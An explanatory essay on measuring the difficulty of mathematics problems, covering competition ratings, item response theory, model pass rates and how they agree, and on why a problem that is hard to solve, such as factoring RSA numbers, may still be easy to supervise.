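# Problem difficulty in mathematics and the difficulty of supervising solutions

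## The question and the terms it needs

Mathematics problems often carry a difficulty rating. The rating may be a level that the makers of a dataset assigned, or the share of people, or of AI models, that solve the problem. Either way, it describes how hard the problem is to *solve*. Researchers who study how people might supervise very capable AI systems also use these ratings to let easy problems stand for work that people can judge and hard problems for work that they cannot. This assumes that a problem that is hard to solve is also hard to supervise. There are well-known cases where this plausible assumption fails.

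### Two problems where solving and checking part

An RSA number is the product of two large secret prime numbers. The security of RSA encryption, which is widely used to protect messages, depends on how hard it is to find the two primes from their product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) estimates the computation at about 4,900 days of work for a single graphics processor (GPU), or about $414,000.

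Checking the answer takes one division. As Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains, anyone with software that handles numbers of that length can divide RSA-260 by the 130-digit number that Lu posted and confirm that the remainder is zero. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints both factors, which end in 581 and 379. A reader can check the last three digits of their product by hand. Multiplying 581 by 379 gives 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199.

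The gap between the effort of factoring a number and that of checking its factors widens as numbers get larger. The previous record, RSA-250, took 2,700 years of processor-core time across tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Sixteen days after Lu had his factors, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored a 270-digit number with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that this took about 30 GPU-years, against roughly 13 for RSA-260, though the processors may differ. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), the page announcing the result, contains little besides the number and its two factors, which is enough for anyone to check the result without trusting Weis, Claude or the software. Factoring a 2,048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take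 about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260 by Cook's estimate, but checking the factors would still take one multiplication.

Factoring may not be hard at all. Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist, and in November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported in early December that RSA was still unbroken. Even without a new algorithm, Lu says he cut the resources needed in practice for the most demanding stage to about a tenth through better engineering. So how hard a problem is to solve depends on who is solving it and with which methods. Even if the rumours were true, the check on a pair of factors would be the same.

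A problem can need no new idea and still have a solution that is hard to check. In 1873 the English amateur mathematician William Shanks gave π to 707 decimal places, worked out by hand. He used a formula known since 1706 that turns π into a long sum of fractions, which leaves only an enormous amount of division and addition. A patient schoolchild could have followed the method. But Shanks made a mistake, and his digits are right only up to the 527th. The error went unnoticed for 71 years, until D. F. Ferguson found it in 1944 with the help of a mechanical desk calculator. A single division settles a factoring claim, but a reader in 1873 would have had to redo most of Shanks's arithmetic to find the mistake.

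### What supervising a model means

A supervisor is the person or model whose labels or verdicts researchers use to train or judge another model. A label is a correct answer, or a worked solution for the model to imitate. A verdict is a judgment of whether a solution the model has produced is right or wrong. Researchers can turn verdicts into rewards during training, and they also use them to grade a finished model.

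The obvious way to label a problem is to solve it, so hard problems are hard to label, and the supervisor may get them wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which holders of doctorates and doctoral students made errors on as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems. Such errors add to label noise, the share of labels in the training data that are wrong.

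A supervisor can also compare the model's answer with a reference answer, which a dataset records as correct. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the automatic version a final-answer reward. A program rewrites the model's final answer in a standard form, so that differences of notation do not count, and gives a reward only if it matches the reference. This takes very little computation and no mathematical understanding. But someone must first obtain the reference answer, and the comparison covers only the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right number passes. Proof tasks usually have no final number to compare.

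That leaves checking the reasoning, which means reading the solution and judging whether each step follows. People can do this, and so can a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. Sun and colleagues train verifiers, which they call process reward models, to predict whether each line of a solution is right. The label for each line comes either from people or from a program that estimates it by having a model continue from that line many times and counting how often it reaches the reference answer.

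The π case shows that supervision can move from one route to another. In Shanks's day, a supervisor had to recompute the digits or check his working. Today anyone can compare his 707 decimals with a stored expansion and find the first mismatch immediately.

### The scalable oversight problem and its stand-ins

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a model a good training signal when it is hard to tell whether its outputs are correct. Hase and colleagues trace this formulation to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The problem matters more as models improve, because people are often least able to judge the outputs they most want from a very capable system.

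It is also awkward to study, because if nobody can judge the outputs, nobody can tell whether a proposed remedy worked. Researchers therefore use problems whose answers they know and withhold some of those answers during training. Sun and colleagues use MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems in five difficulty levels. For levels 1 to 3, they give their models the questions with solutions and answers. For levels 4 and 5, they give the models only the questions during training and use the answers only at the end, to grade the results on a separate set of test problems. Such experiments test for easy-to-hard generalization, which is good performance on hard problems by a model trained with labels for easy problems only.

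The authors say that the set-up simulates a world with many solved problems and some great unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions. A level 5 competition problem is very different from those because its answer is already on file. The experiment needs these answers to run, but having them also makes the "hard" problems easy for the experimenters to grade.

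### Three kinds of difficulty

Much of the confusion here comes from using one word, "hard", for three properties.

- *Solving difficulty* is how hard a problem is to solve for a stated group of people or models.
- *Checking difficulty* is how much effort a stated checker needs, and how often it errs, in judging a given solution to a problem.
- *Supervision difficulty* is how hard it is to supply a correct label or verdict by any route: solving the problem, comparing with a known answer, or checking the reasoning.

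Checking difficulty depends on both the solution and the checker. The same problem can have a correct half-page proof and a correct forty-page proof by cases, and the second will take far longer to check.

Supervision difficulty depends on the other two because a supervisor is free to take the cheapest route that is reliable enough. As a rough formula, for one supervisor and one required level of reliability:

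supervision cost = min(cost of solving, cost of comparing with a reference answer, cost of checking the solution)

A route that is closed to the supervisor, such as comparison where no reference answer exists, counts as requiring infinite effort. The formula leaves out supervisors who mix routes, but two of its implications hold fairly generally. First, a supervisor who can easily solve a problem can easily label it, so the two difficulties go together for easy problems. An exception is that having your own proof does not tell you whether somebody else's different proof is valid. Second, for hard problems, the effort of solving can grow without limit while the minimum stays low, as long as one of the other routes stays easy. Solving RSA-260 cost about $414,000, while checking the answer took a moment of computer time. Supervision gets harder along with solving only where there is no reference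 answer and checking gets harder too.

Hase and colleagues come close to drawing this distinction. They define hard data by people's ability to label it correctly, which is a matter of supervision. Then they list what might make a problem harder:

1. Only people with special training can solve it.
2. It takes people longer to solve.
3. People are less certain that their final solution is correct.
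4. People of similar expertise disagree about the solution while agreeing that there is one.
5. Experts know a reliable method for getting the answer, but it is costly or its output is noisy.

Every item describes people trying to reach the answer themselves, not people judging whether somebody else's solution is right. RSA-260 is hard by the first, second and fifth items, yet supervising a solution to it is trivial. This distinction matters little in Hase and colleagues' own experiments, because their questions are mostly multiple-choice or yes/no, and labeling such a question from scratch means answering it. It matters more when someone applies the same notion of hardness to long solutions written by a model.

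### Measuring a checker

Checking difficulty has two parts, effort and error. Effort is easy to express in minutes or money. Error is harder to express because a checker can either reject a correct solution or accept an incorrect one. Suppose a checker judges these ten solutions.

| Solution | In fact | Checker's verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | accept | yes |
| 2 | correct | accept | yes |
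| 3 | correct | reject | no |
| 4 | correct | accept | yes |
| 5 | incorrect | reject | yes |
| 6 | correct | accept | yes |
| 7 | correct | accept | yes |
| 8 | incorrect | accept | no |
| 9 | correct | reject | no |
| 10 | correct | accept | yes |

The *true positive rate* is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts, here 6 of 8, or 75%. The *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects, here 1 of 2, or 50%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of those two rates, here 62.5%.

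Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 70%, but a checker that accepted all ten solutions without reading them would score 80%. That checker's balanced accuracy would be 50% (a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero), the same as tossing a coin gives on average.

This matters a good deal when the problems differ in difficulty. Models mostly get easy problems right and hard problems wrong, so the mix of solutions that reaches the checker changes along the way. If c is the share of solutions that are correct, then

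accuracy = c × (true positive rate) + (1 − c) × (true negative rate).

When c is 80%, as in the table, the checker's accuracy is 70%. If the same checker, with both of its rates unchanged, is given a batch of hard problems where only 20% of the solutions are correct, its accuracy falls to 55%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that solutions to hard problems are harder to check. Balanced accuracy stays at 62.5% in both cases, so it avoids this error.

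Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't reflect the share of solutions that are correct. This matters if the accepted solutions become training data. In the easy batch, 6 of the 7 accepted solutions are correct. In a hard batch of 100, the checker accepts 15 of the 20 correct solutions and 40 of the 80 incorrect ones, so nearly three quarters of the solutions it accepts are wrong, even though its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions are the same as in the easy batch. A claim that a checker "works as well on hard problems" can therefore be true of its balanced accuracy and badly misleading about the supervision it provides. It is safest to have both rates and the share of correct solutions.

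### The question, stated exactly

When problems are ranked by solving difficulty, does supervision difficulty rise with the rank, for which supervisors, and with what aids?

We need to specify who the supervisors are because they are often not the people or models whose results produced the difficulty ranking. A problem may rank as hard because few teenagers solve it in a competition, yet a professional mathematician may mark their attempts in minutes. A small AI model marking the same attempts may do no better than chance.

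An extreme case of the use of aids came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He released roughly 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages, which no person could check by reading. But a day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

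Tom's Hardware wrote in December that nobody had verified the proof. That conflicts with the Lean check, unless "verified" means that mathematicians have read and followed the argument, which nobody has claimed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians ran several Lean checkers, so an error could get through only if every checker had a bug that let it pass. People still have to read the statement at the top of the code to make sure that it is the Riemann hypothesis and not something weaker. The same article describes a rival draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, about 900 pages long and written without AI. The draft is a small fraction of the length of Alpöge's code, but mathematicians were still working through it a week after computers had finished checking the code.

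## How the difficulty of solving a problem is measured

The numbers that researchers call "difficulty" come from different solvers, and sometimes nobody solved anything to produce them.

### Levels and ratings from people

Sun and colleagues use the MATH dataset's difficulty levels to separate easy problems from hard ones. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took the dataset's problems from American high-school competitions and assigned the levels "following AoPS" (Art of Problem Solving), a company that prepares students for these competitions and hosts a forum and wiki.

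The main competitions are arranged in levels. The AMC 8, AMC 10 and AMC 12 are multiple-choice papers for progressively older students. High scorers on the AMC 10 and AMC 12 can sit the AIME. AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* describes the AIME as a three-hour paper of 15 questions without answer options. The best AIME students go on to national olympiads, where they write proofs, and a few represent the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

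Hendrycks and colleagues set the levels separately for each of seven subjects. The problems people find easiest in a subject are level 1, and those they find hardest are level 5. The first few questions of an AMC 8 are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5. They also note that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a level 3 precalculus problem. An experiment that pools all the subjects and splits the problems by level will probably have some "hard" problems that are easier than some of its "easy" ones.

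The levels are also broad. Level 5 contains just over a quarter of the test problems (1,324 of 5,000), according to *MATH Level 5*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first and last questions on an AIME exam are both rated level 5, though most students who can solve the first have no chance of solving the last.

The MATH paper provides little evidence about how well the levels match what people find hard. In the paper's test, six university students tried 20 random problems in an hour, doing all calculations by hand. The student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time IMO gold medallist got 18. The paper gives only total scores, and 20 problems would be too few to test five levels anyway. The medallist's two misses were arithmetic slips, so none of the problems was hard for that person in the sense the levels are meant to measure. The levels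 did agree with the results of GPT-2, an early language model, which answered about 15% of level 1 problems correctly and about 4% of level 5 problems.

AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings* also has a scale from 1 to 10, and its editors invite people with competition experience to improve the page. A problem at level 1 is to find how many integers x satisfy |x| < 3π (there are 19). One at level 4.5 is to find every positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 12ⁿ + 2011ⁿ is a perfect square. The solver can easily check that n = 1 works, because 2 + 12 + 2011 = 2025 = 45², but must also prove that no other n does. Level 10 is for problems that are too long or tedious even for the IMO.

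The editors warn that many of the ratings are not directly comparable, because contests differ in their rules and time limits. The scale also mostly rates positions in a contest rather than individual problems. In 2019, for example, the same problem appeared as question 24 on one AMC 10 paper and question 22 on the matching AMC 12 paper. The scale puts the last five questions of an AMC 10 at level 3 and the last five of an AMC 12 at level 4, so this problem falls under both levels. The page also gives two ratings for question 10 of the AIME, a 4 in the general scale and a 5 in the AIME entry.

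These ratings affect AI research because datasets copy them. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a collection of olympiad-level problems, takes its difficulty scores from the AoPS page when the page lists the contest, and prompts a language model to rate others. A score of 4.25 in such a dataset may be a wiki editor's estimate for a whole group of questions, even though it looks like a measurement.

*Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) rates individual olympiad problems from 0M to 60M in steps of 5. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), stresses that the ratings are his own opinion. The IMO has three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and 7 points for each problem. Chen gives 5M to the easiest problems that could appear there, 25M to a comfortable middle problem, and 40M to problems on which no country should expect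 full marks. He gives 50M to the hardest problems ever used, which perhaps five contestants or fewer solve.

Chen's ratings assume a well-trained student. If a problem is very easy for anyone who knows projective geometry and hard for everyone else, he rates it 15M, because he expects students to encounter that subject at about that stage of training. He quotes the trainer Arthur Engel, who observed that a problem can go from impossible to trivial once a student has practised a related one. The same is presumably true for a model whose training data included a similar problem, so it is risky to apply ratings meant for students to models.

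Chen's scale also counts the work of writing a complete solution. Problem 4 of the 2012 IMO needs no deep idea, but it has many cases that are easy to get wrong, so he rates it 15M. The AoPS editors ask raters to put more weight on problem-solving and less on technical skill. A long problem that needs care but no insight could therefore rank quite differently on the two scales, even if every rater followed the instructions perfectly.

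Neither scale was a scientific instrument. Chen wanted to help beginners and coaches find suitable practice problems, and to use a pun on the Mohs scale of mineral hardness. In a later post, *MOHS was a mistake* (2024), he complained that his students argue about problem difficulty as people argue about parts of their identity. Earlier research cited in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on expert ratings in general, because expert judges' estimates of difficulty agreed only moderately with how people actually did.

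### When everything in the hardest tier becomes easy

Even a difficulty label that experts assign carefully can stop being useful for comparing models. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark has four tiers of original problems written by mathematicians. The lower tiers start at about advanced undergraduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores could rise no further.

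The two scores are not strictly comparable because the later one is for a corrected set of 43 problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can hardly explain the gap between 5% and nearly 98%.

The mathematicians may have been right that the problems are hard, since research-level mathematics is still very hard for most people, including most mathematicians outside the relevant speciality. But the "Tier 4" label no longer predicts that a leading model will fail, and because all 43 problems share it, it doesn't rank them against each other. A better model than Astra could improve on its score by only a couple of percentage points. An experiment that uses Tier 4 as its "hard" set therefore needs to specify which model the problems are hard for, and at what date.

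### Solve rates from competitions

Contest results allow difficulty to be measured by counting how many entrants solved a problem, rather than by asking for opinions. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AMC and AIME, publishes the percentage of entrants who answer each question correctly. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) publishes scores from which anyone can calculate this percentage. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) collected both. Test specialists call the percentage the "item difficulty", but "solve rate" is clearer because a high number means an easy question.

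A problem's solve rate depends on who attempts it. If half of the entrants solve an AMC 8 question and half solve an AIME question, the AIME question is almost certainly far harder, because its entrants are older and have already done well in another contest. Equal solve rates in two contests mean equal difficulty only if the two groups are equally able. The MAA does not assume that results are comparable even between versions of the same exam. Its committees try to make the versions equally difficult, but they may set different qualifying scores if the score distributions differ significantly, according to MAA guidance on olympiad selection.

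The format of a test also affects how many students answer correctly. Students can use the options in a multiple-choice paper as hints, so AoPS Wiki editors expect more correct answers on AMC questions than on AIME questions of similar difficulty. A student who guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of being right on a question with five options.

A problem's position in the exam can also affect its mean score. At the 2017 IMO, problem 2 had a mean of 2.304 out of 7, and problem 3, set on the same day for the same contestants, had a mean of 0.042. Chen gives both the same difficulty rating, 40M, and attributes the gap to marking and time. Markers gave partial credit for problem 2 so generously that many students got 4 or 5 points for very little progress. Problem 2 also took so much time that few students seriously attempted problem 3, which offered almost no partial credit. When Chen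 has given problem 3 to students by itself, many have solved it.

Chen admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal, and he sometimes defers to the statistics over his own impression. He solved problem 1 of the 2005 IMO immediately, but rated it 20M, which is high for an opening problem, because students from many top countries had missed it. This kind of judgment seems hard to turn into a rule. He had a plausible explanation for why the 2017 statistics were misleading but couldn't think of one for 2005.

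One way to allow for differences between solvers is to rate them too. Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* does this with results from a teaching platform, using a system similar to chess Elo ratings. An Elo system treats each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. If the person fails, the problem's rating rises, and it rises more if the person has a high rating. This handles a mixture of strong and weak users fairly well, though the users all chose to practise on one platform.

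### The Rasch model

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of solvers and the difficulty of problems together, from a record of who solved what. Its simplest member is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. The chance that a person solves a problem depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the problem's difficulty:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

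When a student's ability equals a problem's difficulty, the student has a 50% chance of solving it. For a student of ability 1, the chance of solving a problem of difficulty 0 is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. The chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%.

These two problems could have the same solve rate. Suppose the problem of difficulty 0 appears in a contest where every entrant has ability 0, and the problem of difficulty 2 in one where every entrant has ability 2. Half the entrants in each contest would solve the problem. But if the student of ability 1 entered both contests, they would be nearly three times as likely to solve the easier problem.

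The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Putting two contests on one scale therefore requires some link between them, such as people who took both or problems that appeared in both. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 have shared about half their questions since around 2020. Suppose 27% of AMC 10 entrants and 50% of AMC 12 entrants solve a shared question. If everyone within each group were equally able, the AMC 12 group's ability would be one unit higher than the AMC 10 group's. A question that half the AMC 12 entrants solve would then be one unit harder than a question that half the AMC 10 entrants solve.

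If every solver attempts every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems in the same order as their solve rates and changes only the spacing between them. A change in solve rate from 50% to 73% is one unit on the model's scale, and a change from 95% to 98% is also roughly one unit. The model is most useful when different people attempted different problems, as is usual in competition records.

Guessing needs a correction. If c is the chance of getting a question right by picking at random, the formula becomes

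P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

With five options, c is 0.2, and the student of ability 1 now has a 42% chance of solving the problem of difficulty 2. A researcher who ignored guessing would estimate the difficulty from that 42% as about 1.3 instead of 2.

A more serious assumption is that problems differ only in difficulty. Some problems separate strong solvers from weak ones sharply, and others do so only slightly, perhaps because success depends partly on spotting a trick. The two-parameter model allows for this by multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a number called the discrimination. Here are two invented problems:

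| Problem | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance for ability 0 | Chance for ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 32% | 56% |

If weak solvers find problem A harder than problem B, but strong solvers find B harder, then neither problem is harder for everyone, even though both have a difficulty score. The Rasch model assumes this never happens, so a problem that is harder than another for one solver is harder for every solver. This assumption allows a single ranking, but it may not be true of the problems.

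### How Easy2Hard-Bench builds its scores

Ding and colleagues wanted a continuous difficulty score instead of a few coarse levels. They compared models with one to four parameters and found that the Rasch model, with a guessing term for multiple-choice questions, worked best on their data. Two of the benchmark's six datasets consist of mathematics problems.

The dataset based on human results has 3,975 problems from the AMC, AIME and HMMT. Ding and colleagues fit the model to the published solve rates, rescale the difficulties to run from 0 to 1, and estimate the uncertainty of each. One easy problem, with a difficulty of 0.134, is to find how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other takes 30. A much harder one, at 0.784, is to find the greatest possible number of distinct integers in a 16 × 16 table when no row or column contains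 more than four different integers.

These scores depend on a good deal besides solve rates. Because students usually sit a given contest only once, Ding and colleagues assume that its entrants are equally able every year, an assumption Chen warns against for the IMO, where the strength of the field changes. To compare contests, they use the AoPS ratings as a reference standard. The opinions of wiki editors thus affect a score that seems to come from contest results alone. Ding and colleagues also cite agreement with the AoPS ratings as a reason to trust their scores, but some agreement is to be expected because the ratings helped to set the scale.

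The benchmark also gives models AMC questions without the answer options, but the solve rates come from students who could see them. The guessing term accounts for students who picked at random, but not for those who worked backwards from the options or ruled some out, so a question may be harder for the model than its difficulty score suggests.

The other mathematics dataset covers 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. There were no public records of people solving them, so Ding and colleagues used AI models' results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with problem-by-problem results for more than 5,000 models. A question about five boxes of 50 marbles plus 20 more has a difficulty rating of 0.190. A question about stickers, in which the solver has to work backwards through several gifts, has a rating of 0.759, with an uncertainty of 0.295, which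 is large for a scale from 0 to 1.

Ding and colleagues searched for the subset of models whose average accuracy ranked the problems most like human volunteers did, and used only those models to score difficulty. The volunteers were students who looked at pairs of problems and said which was harder, without having to solve either. The scores matched the volunteers' majority view on about 94% of the pairs that counted. If the researchers used the same judgments to choose the models, as their description suggests, this match is partly a result of the selection. The students also judged how hard the problems looked, which may differ from how hard people would have found them to solve.

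### Pass rates

Researchers often want to know how hard a problem is for the model they are training. They can have the model attempt it several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how many attempts reach the reference answer. If 12 of 16 attempts do, the pass rate is 75%. This method is quick and automatic, it requires no human solvers, and researchers can repeat it whenever the model changes.

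A small number of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate and n is the number of attempts. With 16 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the typical error is 12.5 percentage points, so a problem solved in 10 of 16 attempts may be no easier than one solved in 8.

Pass rates also depend on the reference answer. If the recorded answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly every time gets a pass rate of 0, and the problem looks extremely hard. A bad argument can also pass, because only final answers are compared. Hendrycks and colleagues print a solution by GPT-2 to a problem that asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a > b > 0 and ab = 8. Its inequalities do not follow from one another, but its final answer, 8, is correct.

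Researchers can learn very little about how problems compare from pass rates of 0 and 1. A weak model will fail to solve both an AIME question and the Riemann hypothesis on every attempt, so its pass rates are the same for both. The same happens when a strong model solves every problem, as Astra now nearly does in Tier 4.

More attempts can separate some problems that have the same measured pass rate. A model with a true pass rate of 17% on a problem has about a 5% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so a score of 0 out of 16 does not mean that the model can't solve it. But each attempt gives less information about a problem's difficulty as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. In the Rasch model, this information is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%, so it takes roughly 13 times as many attempts to estimate the second problem's difficulty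 as precisely as the first's.

If a problem's success rate is exactly 0 or 1, the Rasch formula can fit the data only by giving the problem an infinite difficulty. Ding and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which keep the estimates finite by starting from an assumption about how difficulties are distributed. When no solver in the data ever gets a problem right, this assumption determines how high the problem's difficulty score is. Two such problems attempted by the same solvers in the same format get the same score, even if one is much harder than the other.

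### Averages over several models

A mixture of strong and weak models avoids many of the ties, since a problem that all the weak models fail may still divide the strong ones. But the average then depends on which models are in the mixture. Suppose three models have these pass rates on two problems:

| Model | Problem P | Problem Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% |
| Y | 30% | 60% |
| Z | 20% | 50% |

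If a researcher averages the pass rates of solvers X and Y, problem P has a pass rate of 60% and problem Q has 55%, so Q is harder. If the researcher averages Y and Z instead, P has 25% and Q still has 55%, so P is harder. This could happen if P involves a lot of arithmetic and X is good at arithmetic. Both averages are correct, but they describe difficulty for different groups of solvers, as solve rates from two competitions do.

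Ding and colleagues used human players' results to rate the difficulty of chess puzzles. Most models did worse as the ratings rose, but Claude 3 Opus did better on some of the harder puzzles.

Adding many similar models does not help much. Zhou and colleagues cite a comparison of 18 models whose answers to test questions were more like one another's than like people's. In their own study, they had models stand in for 536 school pupils on a 15-question test of subtracting fractions. When told only to answer as a typical pupil would, the models got too much right and varied too little. The difficulties estimated from Gemini 3.0 Flash in its thinking mode had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those for the real pupils. When the prompt listed which of five skills the imagined pupil had mastered, the correlation for the same model rose to 0.86, even though the researchers had drawn the skills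 at random. So the ranking can depend heavily on the prompt, not only on the model.

### Solution length and a model's own rating

Some measures of difficulty require no record of success or failure. The simplest is the length of a solution, either the one in the dataset or one that a model writes. Length makes some sense as a measure because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which the number of steps in a model's solution was one of the features that helped predict how hard people found mathematics questions.

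Chen calls it a common mistake to judge difficulty by length. A long proof may be routine, as Shanks's calculation of π was, and a short one may depend on an idea that almost nobody has. Chen still gives length some weight. In his experience, if a solution is short enough, somebody in the contest will find it by chance however tricky it is, while some problems are too long for anyone to finish in four and a half hours. Length also depends on the writer, since one author may fill a page with steps that another leaves to the reader.

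A researcher can also ask a model how hard a problem is. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) and *Less is More Tokens* (2025) both do this with the AoPS scale. The prompt in *Closing the Data Loop* tells the model to act as an experienced olympiad coach and reply with only a whole number from 1 to 10. *Less is More Tokens* also includes a version of the scale in its prompt, but that version differs from the wiki's current one. For example, it puts question 20 of the AMC 8 at level 1, while the wiki now puts it at 1.5.

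A model that answers such a prompt may be judging the mathematics, or it may be recognising the style of a contest, or recognising the problem and recalling where it appeared. The rating alone is not enough to tell which. The rating can also change from one attempt to the next. Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo three times to rate the difficulty of the same two common-sense questions from 1 to 10. It gave them 4 and 5, then 4 and 3, then 6 and 3, so it rated the second question harder on the first attempt and easier on the other two. Four of the five human volunteers thought the second was harder.

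## Whether the measures of solving difficulty agree

A rank correlation compares how two measures order the same problems. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Correlations between human and model measures of mathematical difficulty often fall between 0.3 and 0.5. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of room for disagreement about which problems are hard. Agreement can also be poor among measures from a single experiment. Hase and colleagues found low correlations among seven measures of hardness in their own data.

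### What a correlation of 0.5 does to a split

Here are two rankings of twelve invented problems, one by the share of students who solve each problem and the other by a model's pass rate. Rank 1 is the easiest.

| Problem | Rank for students | Rank for the model | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 0 |
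| G | 7 | 2 | 25 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| I | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| J | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| K | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| L | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 142. For n problems without ties, the usual formula (Spearman's) is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)),

which gives 1 − 852/1716, or 0.50.

If the set is split into an easy half and a hard half, the easy half is A to F for students and A, B, D, F, G and J for the model. The two splits differ on four of the twelve problems. If a researcher trained the model on the students' easy half and tested it on their hard half, two of the six training problems (C and E) would be hard for the model, and two of the six test problems (G and J) would be easy for it.

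Larger sets give a similar result. If two measures jointly follow a bell curve and their rank correlation is 0.5, about 33% of the problems fall on different sides of the two splits. The figure would be 50% for unrelated measures, so a correlation of 0.5 removes only about a third of the disagreements expected by chance. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of the problems fall on different sides.

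Leaving out the middle of the students' ranking makes it agree better with the model's, but discards a third of the data. If the researcher keeps only the students' four easiest and four hardest problems, only J is among the four at the opposite end of the model's ranking.

### Expert ratings against model results

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a dataset of difficult mathematics questions rated on the AoPS scale. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, got 13% of them right, and the strongest, QwQ-32B, got 95%. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.336 with the share of models that failed each question, and 0.342 with a difficulty estimate from the Rasch model. With correlations of this size, dividing the questions into easier and harder ones by rating would classify roughly 38% of them differently from dividing them by model results.

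Using the Rasch model instead of the plain failure rate makes little difference here because every model attempted every question. Li, Xu and colleagues give an example where it seems to matter more. Two questions had the same number of solvers, 13 of the 35 models, but got difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778, which the researchers attribute to stronger models having solved the first. A Rasch model fitted to those 35 sets of answers alone would give both questions the same difficulty. The gap probably comes from 400 simulated solvers that the researchers added to make the estimates steadier. Without them, the correlation with the ratings is 0.336, the same as for the plain failure rate.

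The models' average accuracy does not fall steadily as the level rises, even though averaging over all the questions at a level should smooth out the oddities of single questions. The rank correlation between level and average accuracy was only −0.515. The paper also reports Kendall's coefficient, which here is the share of pairs of levels in which accuracy rises with level minus the share in which it falls. Its value, −0.511, is what ten levels would give if the models did better on the harder level in 11 of the 45 possible pairs.

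It is unclear to what extent people assigned the "human" ratings. Li, Xu and colleagues mention that researchers now use language models to apply the AoPS scale automatically, and say in the same passage that DeepMath uses this scale. If a model assigned DeepMath's ratings, the 0.34 partly measures how well one model's ratings predict other models' mistakes.

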